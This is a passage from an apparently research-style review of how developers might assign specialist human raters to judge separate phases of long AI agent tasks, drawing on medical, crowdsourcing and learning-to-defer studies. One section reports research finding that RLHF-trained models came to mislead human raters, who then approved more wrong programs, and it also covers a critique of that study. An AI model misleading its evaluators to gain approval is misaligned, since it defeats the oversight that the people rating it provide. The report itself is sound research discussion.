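Lay raters may notice this unevenness themselves. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of health chatbots, participants found accuracy hard to assess but felt more confident judging clarity, relevance and conciseness. Confidence is weak evidence of competence, but the pattern fits the findings on empathy. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement, concludes that experts are often essential in fields such as law, while the combined judgments of non-experts can be reliable on general tasks such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative.

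How a developer identifies specialists also matters. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" meant one person or several. Crowdworkers who claimed expertise in the English language scored 68.5%, and those who did not scored 69.0%. Local students scored 80.8%, although English was their second language. The researchers suspect that the recruitment platform's label did not make clear that they wanted people trained in linguistics. The students may also have tried harder, so their higher score can't be attributed to competence alone.

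All these studies compare trained people with crowdworkers. The gain from splitting feedback by phase depends instead on how much worse a capable programmer would be than an enzymologist at judging the protocol. A skilled outsider knows how to read technical work and may catch many of its faults, so the results for crowdworkers probably overstate the gain.

### Professionals judging work in their own field

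HealthBench, a test of medical answers from AI systems, comes closer to that narrower question. Physicians judged whether each answer met a stated criterion, such as seeking missing context. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Physicians judging the same answer disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion explained 15.8%, leaving 81.8% explained by neither. Physicians therefore differed little in overall strictness, and removing the verdicts of seven outliers cut disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. They could still have differed in competence, because two physicians who each pass 77% of answers may pass different ones. The unexplained variation could include both knowledge that varies from case to case and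 inconsistency. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate the two.

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for a difference when physicians judged cases in their own specialty, and found none. The test was weak because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged, and on average the most common specialty covered only 42% of those cases. Still, this is the closest these studies come to comparing specialists with experts from neighbouring fields, and it doesn't support the premise that competence differs enough to matter.

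Professionals also disagree about longer pieces of work. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), people from 44 occupations compared deliverables in their own line of work without knowing which came from an AI system. Each comparison took over an hour on average. *GDPval* scored each verdict as 0, 0.5 or 1 and defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. Agreement averaged 70.8%, compared with the 50% expected if both graders picked winners by coin toss. An automated grader agreed with the humans 65.7% of the time. The graders also considered style, format and appearance, so some of the disagreement was probably about taste.

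In both fields, automated graders agreed with professionals almost as much as the professionals agreed with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a grader that matched individual HealthBench physicians' labels slightly better than other physicians did (0.698 against 0.672). A specialist may still be more accurate than such a grader, but agreement alone can't show it.

### When competence depends on the system being judged

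A rater's error rate can change when the AI system changes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this by comparing raters' judgments with known answers. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long passages, and gave ten computing and engineering students ten minutes to judge each program it wrote. The students could run the programs and write their own tests, but they still misjudged 31.3% of the programs written before RLHF and 45.7% of those written after it, although the model's programs were hardly more often correct after RLHF. The share of wrong outputs that people approved rose by 18.3 percentage points for programs and by 24.1 points for one version of the question task.

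Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious flaws in the original study's training. In the question task, the original researchers had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model was never given the passage. Training under these conditions could teach a model to sound right but could hardly teach it to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward by becoming less accurate. They reran only one of the experiments and did not repeat the human ratings. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but doubt that the original study shows how often ordinary RLHF does so.

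The flaws in the training do not invalidate the measurements of the raters. The same group of students did much worse at judging one model's programs than another's, so a developer can't assume that competence measured before training will hold afterwards. In one version of the question task, people misjudged 58.5% of answers after RLHF, which is worse than guessing. The Boltzmann model can represent worse-than-chance judgment only with a negative β. Time pressure may explain part of the error rate, since each passage was about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) long and the raters had only three minutes.

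### Whether disagreement among experts limits the gain

If specialists often disagree with one another, sending them the work may seem to gain little. The force of this objection depends on what lies behind the disagreement. Suppose every verdict is either right or wrong, and each of two raters is right with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

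agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 71% then corresponds to an accuracy of 82%, so raters' accuracy can be considerably higher than their agreement rate. A majority vote of three such raters would be right about 91% of the time. Disagreement of this kind limits the accuracy of a single specialist, but a developer can get more accurate judgments by paying several specialists to rate the same work. Extra votes help much less if the specialists share a blind spot. *Counting on Consensus* warns that experts with similar backgrounds can agree closely while amplifying one another's biases.

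Some disagreement comes from missing information. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when a HealthBench question left out context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was. Better instructions or a fuller record might therefore help as much as a better-qualified rater, although these differences in uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

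Experts can also be inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypia, a borderline diagnosis, repeated their earlier verdict only 53% of the time. Choosing a better specialist can achieve little in such cases. If raters disagree about taste or values, there may be no single right verdict.

The objection is strongest when the pieces of work being compared are close in quality. In *GDPval*, graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's, so agreement may fall as agents improve. The objection is weaker for serious faults that are hard to see. Two enzymologists may disagree about which of two good protocols is better, but both would probably reject a protocol whose temperature destroys the enzyme.

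## Choosing which rater judges which phase

A developer who splits the judging has to assign each phase to someone who can judge it. In the enzyme study, job titles are enough to tell the enzymologist from the statistician. Assigning raters is harder when ten enzymologists are available but only two know this family of enzymes, or when a step requires a skill that no job title covers. The case for splitting depends on the assumption that whoever assigns the raters can tell in advance who is competent at what.

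### Fixed rules and raters' own claims

The simplest method is a fixed rule that assigns each label to a person or team. Many software projects keep a list of code owners, the people who must approve changes to each part of the code. A developer could likewise send every protocol to the enzymologists and every script to the programmers. The rule needs no data about individual raters, but it treats everyone assigned to a label as equally competent, and it sends work to the wrong raters when the label is wrong.

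*Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing* (2026) gives an idea of how much wrong labels reduce the benefit of using specialists, though its experts are AI models. Seven models each learned from the prompts of one benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and each new prompt then went to one of the seven. Routing by the true benchmark cut prediction error by 0.086 on the paper's logarithmic scale. Routing by a classifier's prediction of the benchmark cut it by 0.064, so imperfect labels removed about a quarter of the gain. The paper's own method, which does not define its experts by benchmark, cut it by 0.118, so the obvious labels were not the best way to divide the work even when they were correct.

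Developers can also ask raters what they are able to judge. In the pronoun test described earlier, crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English did no better than those who did not. *StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run an online store, recruited its human comparison group from contract experts who reported e-commerce experience. Nobody independently verified their qualifications, but later assignments favoured people who had already done well. Even so, the people who did more of the work scored slightly lower, since the average score was 0.708 across all results and 0.724 when each person counted equally. With 11 people and tasks of varying difficulty, this may be chance.

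A rater's claim of expertise should be more informative when it is about a particular piece of work than when it is general. Many academic conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want. *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues, 2023) points out that bids reflect willingness as well as expertise, and that reviewers make them after only a brief look at the paper. For their dataset, the researchers instead asked 58 people in the field to rate their expertise on papers they had already read. A developer could similarly let raters look through a phase before agreeing to judge it.

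People will admit that they are unsuited to a task, at least when they lose nothing by it. For *RATE* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), researchers received emails about new papers that resembled their own work and rated their expertise from 1 to 5. Of the 1,055 ratings, only 43% were a 4 or 5, and 29% were a 1 or 2. Paid raters have more reason to overstate their expertise, because they lose income by turning work down.

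### Matching raters to items by their past work

Major AI conferences now receive over ten thousand papers per cycle, too many to assign to reviewers by hand, so organisers use software that compares each submission with the reviewers' own publications. An older program, the Toronto Paper Matching System, compares the words in the texts and gives rare words more weight. Newer programs use language models to compare meaning.

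Stelmakh and colleagues tested such programs by giving them a reviewer and two papers and checking whether they picked the paper the reviewer was better qualified to judge. Guessing would be wrong half the time. The programs were wrong in 12% to 30% of easy cases, where the reviewer's self-ratings for the two papers were far apart, and in 36% to 43% of cases where the reviewer had high expertise on both. In newer tests by Yang, Zhao and colleagues (*MERIT*, 2026), the best program ordered 77.8% of pairs correctly, and the Toronto system 70.0%.

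Some matching errors come from treating all overlap between a reviewer's expertise and a paper as equally important. Liu and colleagues describe a reviewer who works on document retrieval but once co-authored a paper on graph learning. A program that scores reviewers by their single most similar paper will rank this person highly for a graph-learning submission. Yang and colleagues describe a paper that proposes a new training algorithm and tests it on standard benchmarks. A benchmark specialist and an optimisation specialist both have relevant expertise, but the optimisation specialist can better judge the paper's main contribution.

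Yang and colleagues have a language model list three to six kinds of expertise that each paper requires and mark one or two as core. A reviewer qualifies only if their publications show at least one core kind and at least one other. For the enzyme protocol, the list might mark enzyme kinetics as core and laboratory automation as non-core, so an automation engineer who had never worked with enzymes would not qualify. Without such a list, language models accept too many reviewers. One that Yang and colleagues tested this way found 95.7% of the suitable reviewers, but only about half of the people it accepted were suitable.

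"Suitable" here means that the reviewers rated their own expertise highly. A program that matched these ratings perfectly would reproduce any overconfidence in them. Publications show what people have worked on, which is not quite the same as whether they would notice a fault in someone else's work.

### What perfect knowledge of competence would be worth

A rater's record of past verdicts is the most direct evidence of competence. Daniels-Koch and Freedman used a simulation of the expertise problem to measure how much a developer could gain by learning from such a record.

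Each rater has a field with a centre. The further a pair of attempts lies from it, the lower the rater's reliability, the β in the Boltzmann formula. In simplified form:

β(A, B) = exp[−(w × distance)²]

The distance is how far the pair A and B lies from the centre of the rater's field, and w sets how quickly the rater's competence falls with distance. β is 1 at the centre, 0.37 when w × distance is 1, and 0.02 when w × distance is 2, where the rater is close to guessing.

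Four simulated raters had fields spaced evenly across the range of possible behaviour. The AI system learned either to balance a pole on a moving cart or to make a simulated two-legged figure walk. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final reward over five runs.

| Choice of rater | Choice of pairs to compare | Cartpole balance | Walker walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Pairs on which reward models disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
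| Most competent | Pairs on which reward models disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most competent | Similar attempts | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most competent | Mix of both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the most competent rater more than tripled the reward on the walking task. It nearly doubled the reward on the cartpole task, but that evidence is weak because the results varied so much across five runs that the difference is only about 1.7 times its standard error.

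The algorithm knew every rater's β, so these figures measure the benefit of perfect information. Daniels-Koch and Freedman write that, judging from their first attempts, inferring the raters' expertise would be hard.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman's simulation also contained pairs that no rater could judge well, which they call inter-domain queries. If one rater knows slow gaits and another knows fast ones, neither is competent to compare a slow attempt with a fast one. Choosing the best rater does not help with these pairs because even that rater judges them poorly. They tried to avoid such pairs by asking about similar attempts. On the cartpole task this lowered the reward from 756 to 580, possibly because many of the pairs were too alike to give the reward model much information. Mixing the two criteria raised it to 794.

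Comparing whole agent tasks raises the same difficulty. Suppose one attempt at the enzyme study has a better protocol and another has a better statistical analysis. The enzymologist can compare the protocols and the statistician can compare the analyses, but neither is well qualified to judge which study is better overall.

### Deciding when to ask, and whom

Daniels-Koch and Freedman's algorithm has to choose a rater for every question. A developer also has to decide whether another verdict is worth paying for. Freedman and colleagues model this choice as a hidden utility bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine with unknown odds. The model has three parts:

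- Items have values that the raters can see but the system can't.
- Arms are the options open to the system. Each arm yields the various items in fixed proportions, which the system doesn't know at first.
- Raters, whom the paper calls teachers, each have a reliability β and a price per question.

At each step, the system either pulls an arm or asks a rater. If it pulls an arm, it receives an item and gains the item's value without observing it. If it asks a rater, it pays to learn which of two items the rater prefers. The goal is to gain as much value as possible over time, with later gains counting for less. The system may settle on the wrong arm if it asks too few questions, but each question costs money and uses a step that could have gone to pulling an arm.

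Freedman and colleagues' solution, active teacher selection, assigns a probability to each possible set of item values and arm proportions and updates these probabilities after every observation. Before each step, it simulates many possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total value, which may be pulling an arm or questioning a particular rater.

They tested it on a system that recommends conferences to a doctoral student. The arms are three conferences, and the items are applied, benchmark and theory papers, which are worth 8, 5 and 1 to the student in the paper's example. A conference with 80% applied and 20% theory papers is therefore worth 6.6 on average, and one with 20% applied and 80% benchmark papers is worth 5.6. The raters are three professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The first guesses, the second does little better, and the third is practically always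 right. Even between an applied paper and a theory paper, the second professor picks the better one only 52% of the time.

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 versions of this problem 25 times each, for 1,000 steps per run. Active teacher selection gained more value than strategies that mixed questions with random recommendations for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped asking. But those strategies consulted only the second professor, so the comparison gives little evidence about the benefit of choosing a rater.

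A fairer test of routing kept the same algorithm but assigned a random professor to each question. The random version gained less value throughout and typically failed to find the best conference. When the algorithm could choose the professor, it also estimated the values of the paper types much more accurately. The advantage of choosing was larger than a developer could expect, because two of the three professors were nearly useless, so random assignment wasted about two thirds of the questions.

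The cost of asking each rater also matters. In a simulated vaccine trial, the raters were medical tests, ranging from cheap symptom surveys to expensive laboratory tests. Active teacher selection found the best vaccine with few tests. A strategy that never tested anyone gained slightly more value during the trial because it saved the cost of testing, but it could not identify the best vaccine.

In the main experiments, the system knew each rater's β from the start. Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate it. Every rater compares the same two items many times, and P is the share of comparisons in which the rater picks the worse one:

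estimated β = ln(1/P − 1)

A rater who picks the worse protocol 10% of the time gets an estimate of 2.2, and one who does so 30% of the time gets 0.85. Each estimate is the true β multiplied by the gap in quality, so estimates are comparable only between raters who saw the same pair. In simulations with two raters whose true β values were 0.01 and 1, the typical error was about 0.25, which is small enough to distinguish an expert from someone who guesses but too large to rank two experts. The method also requires someone to know which item is better. Real raters would remember their earlier answers, so a developer would need many pairs with a similar gap rather than the same pair repeated.

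### Why a less reliable rater can be more informative

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) showed that the most reliable rater is not always the most useful one to ask. A rater with a β of 50 will pick the better of two protocols practically every time, whether the gap between them is 0.4 points or 2, so the answers reveal which protocol is better but not by how much. A rater with a β of 1 picks the better protocol 60% of the time when the gap is 0.4 and 88% of the time when it is 2, so the rate of mistakes over many comparisons reveals the size of the gap.

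The size can affect the decision. In the conference example, if applied papers were worth 6 instead of 8, the three types would stay in the same order, but the second conference would become the better choice, at 5.2 against 5.0.

Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 raters, with β values from 0 to 4, comparing invented restaurants. For each of 100 questions, their algorithm chose the rater whose answer was expected to improve the estimate most. This gave more accurate results than always asking the most reliable rater. The algorithm tended to choose reliable raters first, to establish which features made a restaurant better or worse, and less reliable ones later, to establish by how much.

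This is a poor reason to hire less competent people to judge agent tasks. The effect depends on mistakes being random and becoming rarer as the difference grows. If a rater misses a fault out of ignorance, asking them again won't show how serious it is. A developer who wants to know the size of a difference can also ask a competent rater for a score.

### Learning to defer to one of several people

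Research on learning to defer studies a similar choice, sometimes using verdicts from real people. For each case, a program either accepts an AI system's answer or passes the case to a human expert. Ideally, it defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the AI system. If several experts are available, the program must also choose among them.

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, choose the rater in two steps. The AI system first produces a list of plausible answers. If the list has only one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the case goes to the expert who has been most accurate at telling the listed answers apart. An expert who is mediocre overall but best at distinguishing cats from dogs would get the images that might show either. In the enzyme study, if an automatic check had narrowed a fault down to the temperature or the acidity,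 the best rater would be whoever had been most accurate at telling those two faults apart.

They tested the method on small photographs that 2,571 people had labelled. It reached 99.2% to 99.5% accuracy, depending on the AI system, compared with 98.95% for the best single person and 91% to 93% for the AI systems alone. Choosing among people thus gained at most about half a percentage point over always asking the best one, but the method consulted people on only 49% to 64% of the images. Some of the human labels used to set up the tests were resampled from people's recorded error patterns.

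*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used the same photographs with added noise and divided the annotators into three groups. The groups' average accuracies were almost equal, between 43% and 45%, but the program got more accurate answers than one that picked a group at random. Routing by phase relies on this pattern, in which people are about equally good overall but good at different things. The program may also have gained accuracy by asking people about easier images.

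Tests with real annotators often can't show whether a program has learned one person's strengths. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), the worker behind each "expert" could change from one image to the next. With 20 such experts, one method passed at least 99% of cases to people rather than the AI system. *DeferredSeg* (2026), which concerns medical images, uses clinicians' existing annotations in place of the answers they would give if asked.

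*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used readings of 324 chest X-rays by up to ten radiologists. Different radiologists had read different images, which left too little data to learn each one's strengths, so the study pooled their readings into a single "meta-expert". Deferring to the meta-expert gave 92.0% accuracy, no better than the AI system alone. A version that could also show the radiologist the AI system's answer when this was likely to help reached 97.5%.

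### How much data routing needs

Labelling a photograph takes seconds, so researchers can collect many labels from each person. Bary and colleagues used 800 labels per person to assess what each was good at, and considered that a small number. In *GDPval*, professionals took over an hour on average for each comparison. At that speed, one rater would need about 20 weeks of full-time work to make 800 comparisons.

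A rough assessment needs fewer protocols. Suppose one enzymologist judges 90% of protocols correctly and another 80%. If each judges 100 protocols whose quality is already known, the expected difference of 10 percentage points is twice its standard error, which is about the least a developer should rely on. This would still take each rater around 100 hours for a single phase. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method meant to reduce this burden by adapting to each new expert from a small set of labelled examples.

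The premise is therefore fairly safe for large differences between professions, since a job title and a short test will usually show that a librarian should not judge the statistics. It is much weaker for differences within a profession, where collecting the record needed to find the best enzymologist may cost more than that person's extra accuracy is worth.

A rater's long track record can also go out of date. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, found nine image annotators who had passed attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. They also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their program takes into account whether an expert's recent answers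 were right. It outperformed standard deferral, though the experts in those tests were simulated.

The best rater may also be busy. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculate when an AI system's answer should go to an expert who has a queue of other cases. The expected harm from a wrong answer has to outweigh the effort of the review plus the delay it causes for later cases. By the same reasoning, work should sometimes go to the second-best statistician, even if one is much better than the others.

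Saketos and colleagues also describe a problem with learning from experience. Their program can check whether the AI system was right only by consulting an expert. If early results make the AI system look better than it is, the program stops consulting experts and never corrects the overestimate. Their solution is to use a pessimistic estimate of the AI system's accuracy until enough evidence has come in. Similarly, a good enzymologist who makes two early mistakes may get no more protocols to judge, and so no chance to improve their record. Developers can guard against this by occasionally sending work to raters who have judged little.

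### Overconfident raters, missing experts and wrong labels

Assigning each phase to the rater with the highest estimated competence favours raters whose competence has been overestimated. If ten equally good enzymologists rated their own skill, the most overconfident one would get every protocol. Test scores have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because the top scorer in a short test has usually been partly lucky. Retesting the chosen rater on new items would give a fairer estimate, and planting faults in normal work would show whether the rater performs as well there.

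An algorithm that picks the rater with the highest β will choose someone even when nobody is competent. If the enzyme comes from a newly discovered organism, for example, and none of the available enzymologists has worked with anything like it, the algorithm will still choose one of them, and the verdict will look like any other specialist's. A developer should therefore set a minimum competence and treat a phase as unjudged if no rater reaches it. It may be possible to divide the phase further, so that one person judges the chemistry and another the laboratory robot's instructions. A rater from a neighbouring field might also be able to judge the phase with help from an AI system, as the radiologists did, or might rule out one option without knowing which of the others is right.

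Finally, a phase may go to the wrong person because its label is wrong. How much this matters depends on how often it happens and how badly a specialist does outside their own field. If a share p of the labels is correct, the average accuracy of routing by label is:

accuracy = p × (accuracy in own field) + (1 − p) × (accuracy outside it)

In a made-up example, specialists are right 90% of the time in their own field and 65% outside it, while a generalist is right 80% of the time everywhere. The specialists beat the generalist only if more than 60% of the labels are correct. If they are right only 85% of the time in their own field, the threshold rises to 75%. For comparison, Qi and colleagues' annotators agreed on the phase of an error in only 61.8% of cases on long coding runs, though labels that name a profession may be easier to apply.

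Raters can catch some of these mistakes if the developer lets them return work outside their field and pays them for the time they spent looking at it. A programmer who is assigned a protocol, for example, can return it. This does not help when the rater has no reason to suspect a problem, as with the unit error in the enzyme study.

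## Working and judging with only a part in view

The case for splitting depends on raters being able to judge a phase from its own record and a little context. If a phase makes no sense on its own, even a well-chosen specialist will judge it badly. Crowdsourcing researchers have tested something similar by dividing complex jobs among online workers who each saw only a small part, and a few AI researchers have divided the judging itself. The crowdsourcing evidence is less direct, because a worker who writes a paragraph needs to know different things from a rater who checks one.

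### Editing and writing in small pieces

Kittur (2015) points out that if a hundred online workers all tried to improve the same draft paper, they would duplicate one another's work, disagree, and make changes without knowing the rest of the text. He was introducing a reprint of a 2010 paper by Bernstein, Little and colleagues on Soylent, a Microsoft Word add-in that sends passages to paid workers for editing. Bernstein and colleagues found that about 30% of what workers returned on open-ended tasks was poor. One worker corrected a single misspelt word in a paragraph full of mistakes, and another, asked to reword a phrase, replaced one adjective with ten.

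Soylent therefore gives each worker a narrower job, in a procedure called find-fix-verify:

1. **Find.** Up to ten workers each mark at least one passage that needs attention. The program keeps the passages that at least 20% of them marked.
2. **Fix.** Three to five other workers each rewrite a marked passage. They can read the whole paragraph but can edit only the sentences that contain the passage.
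3. **Verify.** Three to five new workers vote on the rewrites. Nobody who wrote a rewrite for that paragraph may vote.

Finding and fixing are separate tasks because workers who could choose which error to fix would pick the easiest. In a test on five texts with 49 errors, the workers caught 33 and repaired 29 of those, while Word's grammar checker found 15. Of the 62 corrections workers proposed, 28 were ungrammatical, yet the vote usually picked a good one. This suggests that people are better at checking edits than at making them, which is encouraging for splitting up the judging of long tasks, since raters only have to check.

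A paragraph is usually enough context for spelling and grammar, but it doesn't give workers knowledge of the subject. Workers editing one text didn't know what a GUI (graphical user interface) was, so they couldn't tell that the author meant the plural. Kittur adds that quality can suffer when a change affects a large area of text or several separate places.

Writing something new also takes a plan. CrowdForge, another system for online workers, borrows its steps from distributed computing. In the partition step, a worker divides the job, for example by outlining an article. In the map step, other workers each do a small piece, such as finding one fact for one heading. In the reduce step, another worker combines the pieces, turning the facts under a heading into a paragraph. Groups that wrote short articles about New York City this way got slightly better ratings than individuals who wrote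 a whole article for about the same pay. The program could join the paragraphs end to end because they hardly depended on one another. But they all depended on the outline, and in one article a bad outline damaged everything written from it.

In a third system, Turkomatic, the workers themselves decide how to divide the job. *Mechanical Novel* (Kim, Sterman and colleagues, 2017) reports that Turkomatic's workers needed experts to step in and keep them on course, and that CrowdForge needed someone to set the broad division of tasks at the start. In both systems, workers could manage without seeing the whole job only because someone else could see it.

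### One person working in pieces

These systems broke work into pieces and spread it over many people at the same time. In 2015, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, in *Break It Down*, looked at the effect of the pieces alone by having the same person do all of them. Their 110 participants each did one type of task, both whole and in pieces:

- **Arithmetic:** adding ten prices on a receipt, either all together or one at a time with a running total.
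- **Sorting:** ranking seven lines of numbers, either by dragging them into order or by comparing two lines at a time.
- **Transcription:** typing out 30 seconds of speech, either from one clip or from five short ones.

Working in pieces took longer overall, although the difference for transcription was not significant. But it led to fewer errors on all three tasks, and 77% of participants preferred it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the extra steps replaced some of the mental work, as when people wrote down a running total instead of remembering it.

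If judging works the same way, one rater who gives a separate verdict on each phase would make fewer mistakes than one who gives a single verdict at the end. But the experiment gives no reason to hand the pieces to different people, and its pieces were unusually self-contained, since a person can tell which of two lines has more odd numbers without seeing the whole list.

### When the pieces depend on one another

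Expert work is harder to split up. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues tried dividing it among small groups of paid specialists who followed a plan. Each task in the plan has a fixed type of input and output and one person responsible for it. To turn a sketch of an app into a working prototype, a designer draws a rough mock-up, a usability researcher lists its faults, and the designer revises it. A developer then builds the prototype, the researcher tests it with users, and the developer fixes the problems.

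Retelny and colleagues compared three of these flash teams with three teams that had the same assignment and software but made their own plans. All six produced acceptable apps. The flash teams needed 13 hours of work on average and the others nearly 24. Every flash team took less time than every self-managed team, though the smallest gap was only 17 minutes. With so few teams, chance alone would make all three flash teams faster than all three others one time in 20.

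The members of the self-managed teams were just as skilled, but they often did tasks in the wrong order. For example, they tested the early mock-up with users and never evaluated the prototype itself. Whoever wrote the flash teams' plan had already put the tasks in the right order. Flash team members could also see the full timeline, share files and talk to one another.

A plan made in advance can't anticipate everything. Retelny and colleagues let teams recruit extra people as needed, and one developer brought in a specialist to connect the app to Facebook. Kim and colleagues argue more generally that fixed workflows are fragile, because changing one part of a complex product may require changing other parts that the workflow treats as finished.

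In *Coordinating Advanced Crowd Work*, Crowston, Mitchell and Østerlund studied a project that didn't give its volunteers enough of a plan. In 2013, Galaxy Zoo Quench invited the public to carry out an astronomy study from start to finish. Volunteers were to classify images of galaxies, including some that had stopped forming stars, then analyse the data and write a journal article. The classification succeeded because a volunteer can describe one galaxy without knowing about the rest.

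The project then stalled at the analysis. The volunteers had the skills to run analyses and could work in parallel, but they didn't know which ones would support a publishable paper. When the lead scientist became unavailable, nobody took over the role, and the writing never began. Crowston and colleagues distinguish knowing how to do a task from knowing what the people who use its output will find useful.

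The project at first classified each galaxy by whichever label had the most votes, as earlier projects had done, so a galaxy with seven votes for "neither" and 11 votes spread over three more interesting answers counted as "neither". The count was accurate, but the rule didn't suit the research question and the project had to change it.

### Checking local work against a shared goal

Kim and colleagues built their system, Mechanical Novel, for short stories, in which almost every part depends on the others. Workers first write a draft of six scenes. Five workers then write critiques of the story, each with a suggestion that begins "What if". Others vote for the best suggestion, which becomes the goal for the next revision. Ten workers vote on which scenes must change to meet that goal, and any scene with at least four votes goes to other workers for rewriting. In a comparison system, workers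 also voted on which scenes to edit and then edited them, but without first agreeing on a goal.

Kim and colleagues planted one flaw in each of six versions of a story to see which flaws each system would catch. The table gives the share of workers' votes that went to a scene containing the flaw.

| Planted flaw | Without a shared goal | With a shared goal |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt ending | 30% | 61% |
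| Unnecessary characters | 43% | 70% |
| Child who speaks like an adult | 48% | 67% |
| Change in point of view | 40% | 57% |
| Typing and grammar errors | 50% | 9% |
| Telling instead of showing | 23% | 23% |

Each figure is based on about 30 votes, and only the differences for the abrupt ending and the typing errors are statistically significant. Workers also did not always fix the flaws they noticed. Those with a shared goal were good at spotting scenes with unnecessary characters, but none of their four edits solved the problem.

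In a second test, both systems revised the same five first drafts, and 215 readers compared the results. They preferred the Mechanical Novel version by 133 votes to 82 and were more than twice as likely to say it had the more complete plot. The Mechanical Novel stories were also over 60% longer, which may have won them some votes. Readers judged that the comparison system's stories had fewer spelling and grammar mistakes, by 130 votes to 82.

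The two systems used the same kind of workers on the same stories, but the workers noticed different faults because they had different questions in mind. So giving raters context may not be enough. Someone who reads a whole trajectory with the user's goal in mind could overlook a small error in the code, and someone who checks the code line by line could overlook that it solves the wrong problem. It would be safer to ask for separate verdicts on whether the code is correct and whether it meets the user's goal.

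### Which kinds of work split well

Proofreading, transcription and galaxy classification split well because workers can tell from each piece alone what a good result would look like, and the pieces hardly affect one another. This is nearly pure horizontal decomposition. Short factual articles split fairly well for the same reason, once someone has a good outline. Designing an app is a vertical chain, and it split well only when a plan fixed what each task had to pass to the next. Stories and original research split badly because what one part should contain depends on what the others turn out to contain.

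Most of the long agent tasks that a developer would want specialists to rate look more like research than proofreading. Raters have one advantage over crowdworkers because the work is already finished. They don't have to coordinate changes, and they can see in the record what the next phase needed. The remaining difficulty is how much of that record each rater has to read.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

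In 2020, the research organisation Ought tested directly whether people can judge a complex argument when each of them sees only one step. The arguments were about film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert:

1. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false.
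2. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, by supporting it with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations.
3. Another expert who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.
4. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step. Some estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations. Others assumed that the subclaims were true and estimated how likely the main claim was.
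5. At least four judges rated each step. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed, so one failed step was enough to reject it.

The main analysis covers 49 of these argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Ought also made simpler versions, in which judges saw only the claim (depth 0) or the claim with quotations but no subclaims (depth 1). The full trees (depth 2) had 4.2 steps on average. Across the three versions, Ought collected 2,722 judgments.

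A step passed if a chosen percentile of its judgments was above a chosen threshold. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, for example, the judgment a quarter of the way up from the lowest had to be above 50%. Ought chose the settings for each depth after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

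| What each judge saw | Settings | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | Chosen afterwards | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Claim and quotations | Chosen afterwards | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| One step of the full tree | Chosen afterwards | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| One step of the full tree | 25th percentile, 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

With full trees and the best settings, ten of the 24 true claims were accepted and only one of the 25 false ones. But those settings were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, which in effect let the most doubtful judge decide each step. A full tree received about 32 judgments on average, and one very sceptical judge could be enough to get the claim rejected. With the more ordinary settings in the last row, accuracy was nine percentage points better than a coin toss, or about 1.3 standard errors. Ought calls the method brittle, and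 its results don't show whether full trees worked better than quotations alone.

### Why the judges went wrong

A developer can learn more from the mistakes than from the averages. Ought lists nine false claims that the method accepted with the ordinary settings, although the precision and accuracy it reports imply eight. In eight of the nine, judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing.

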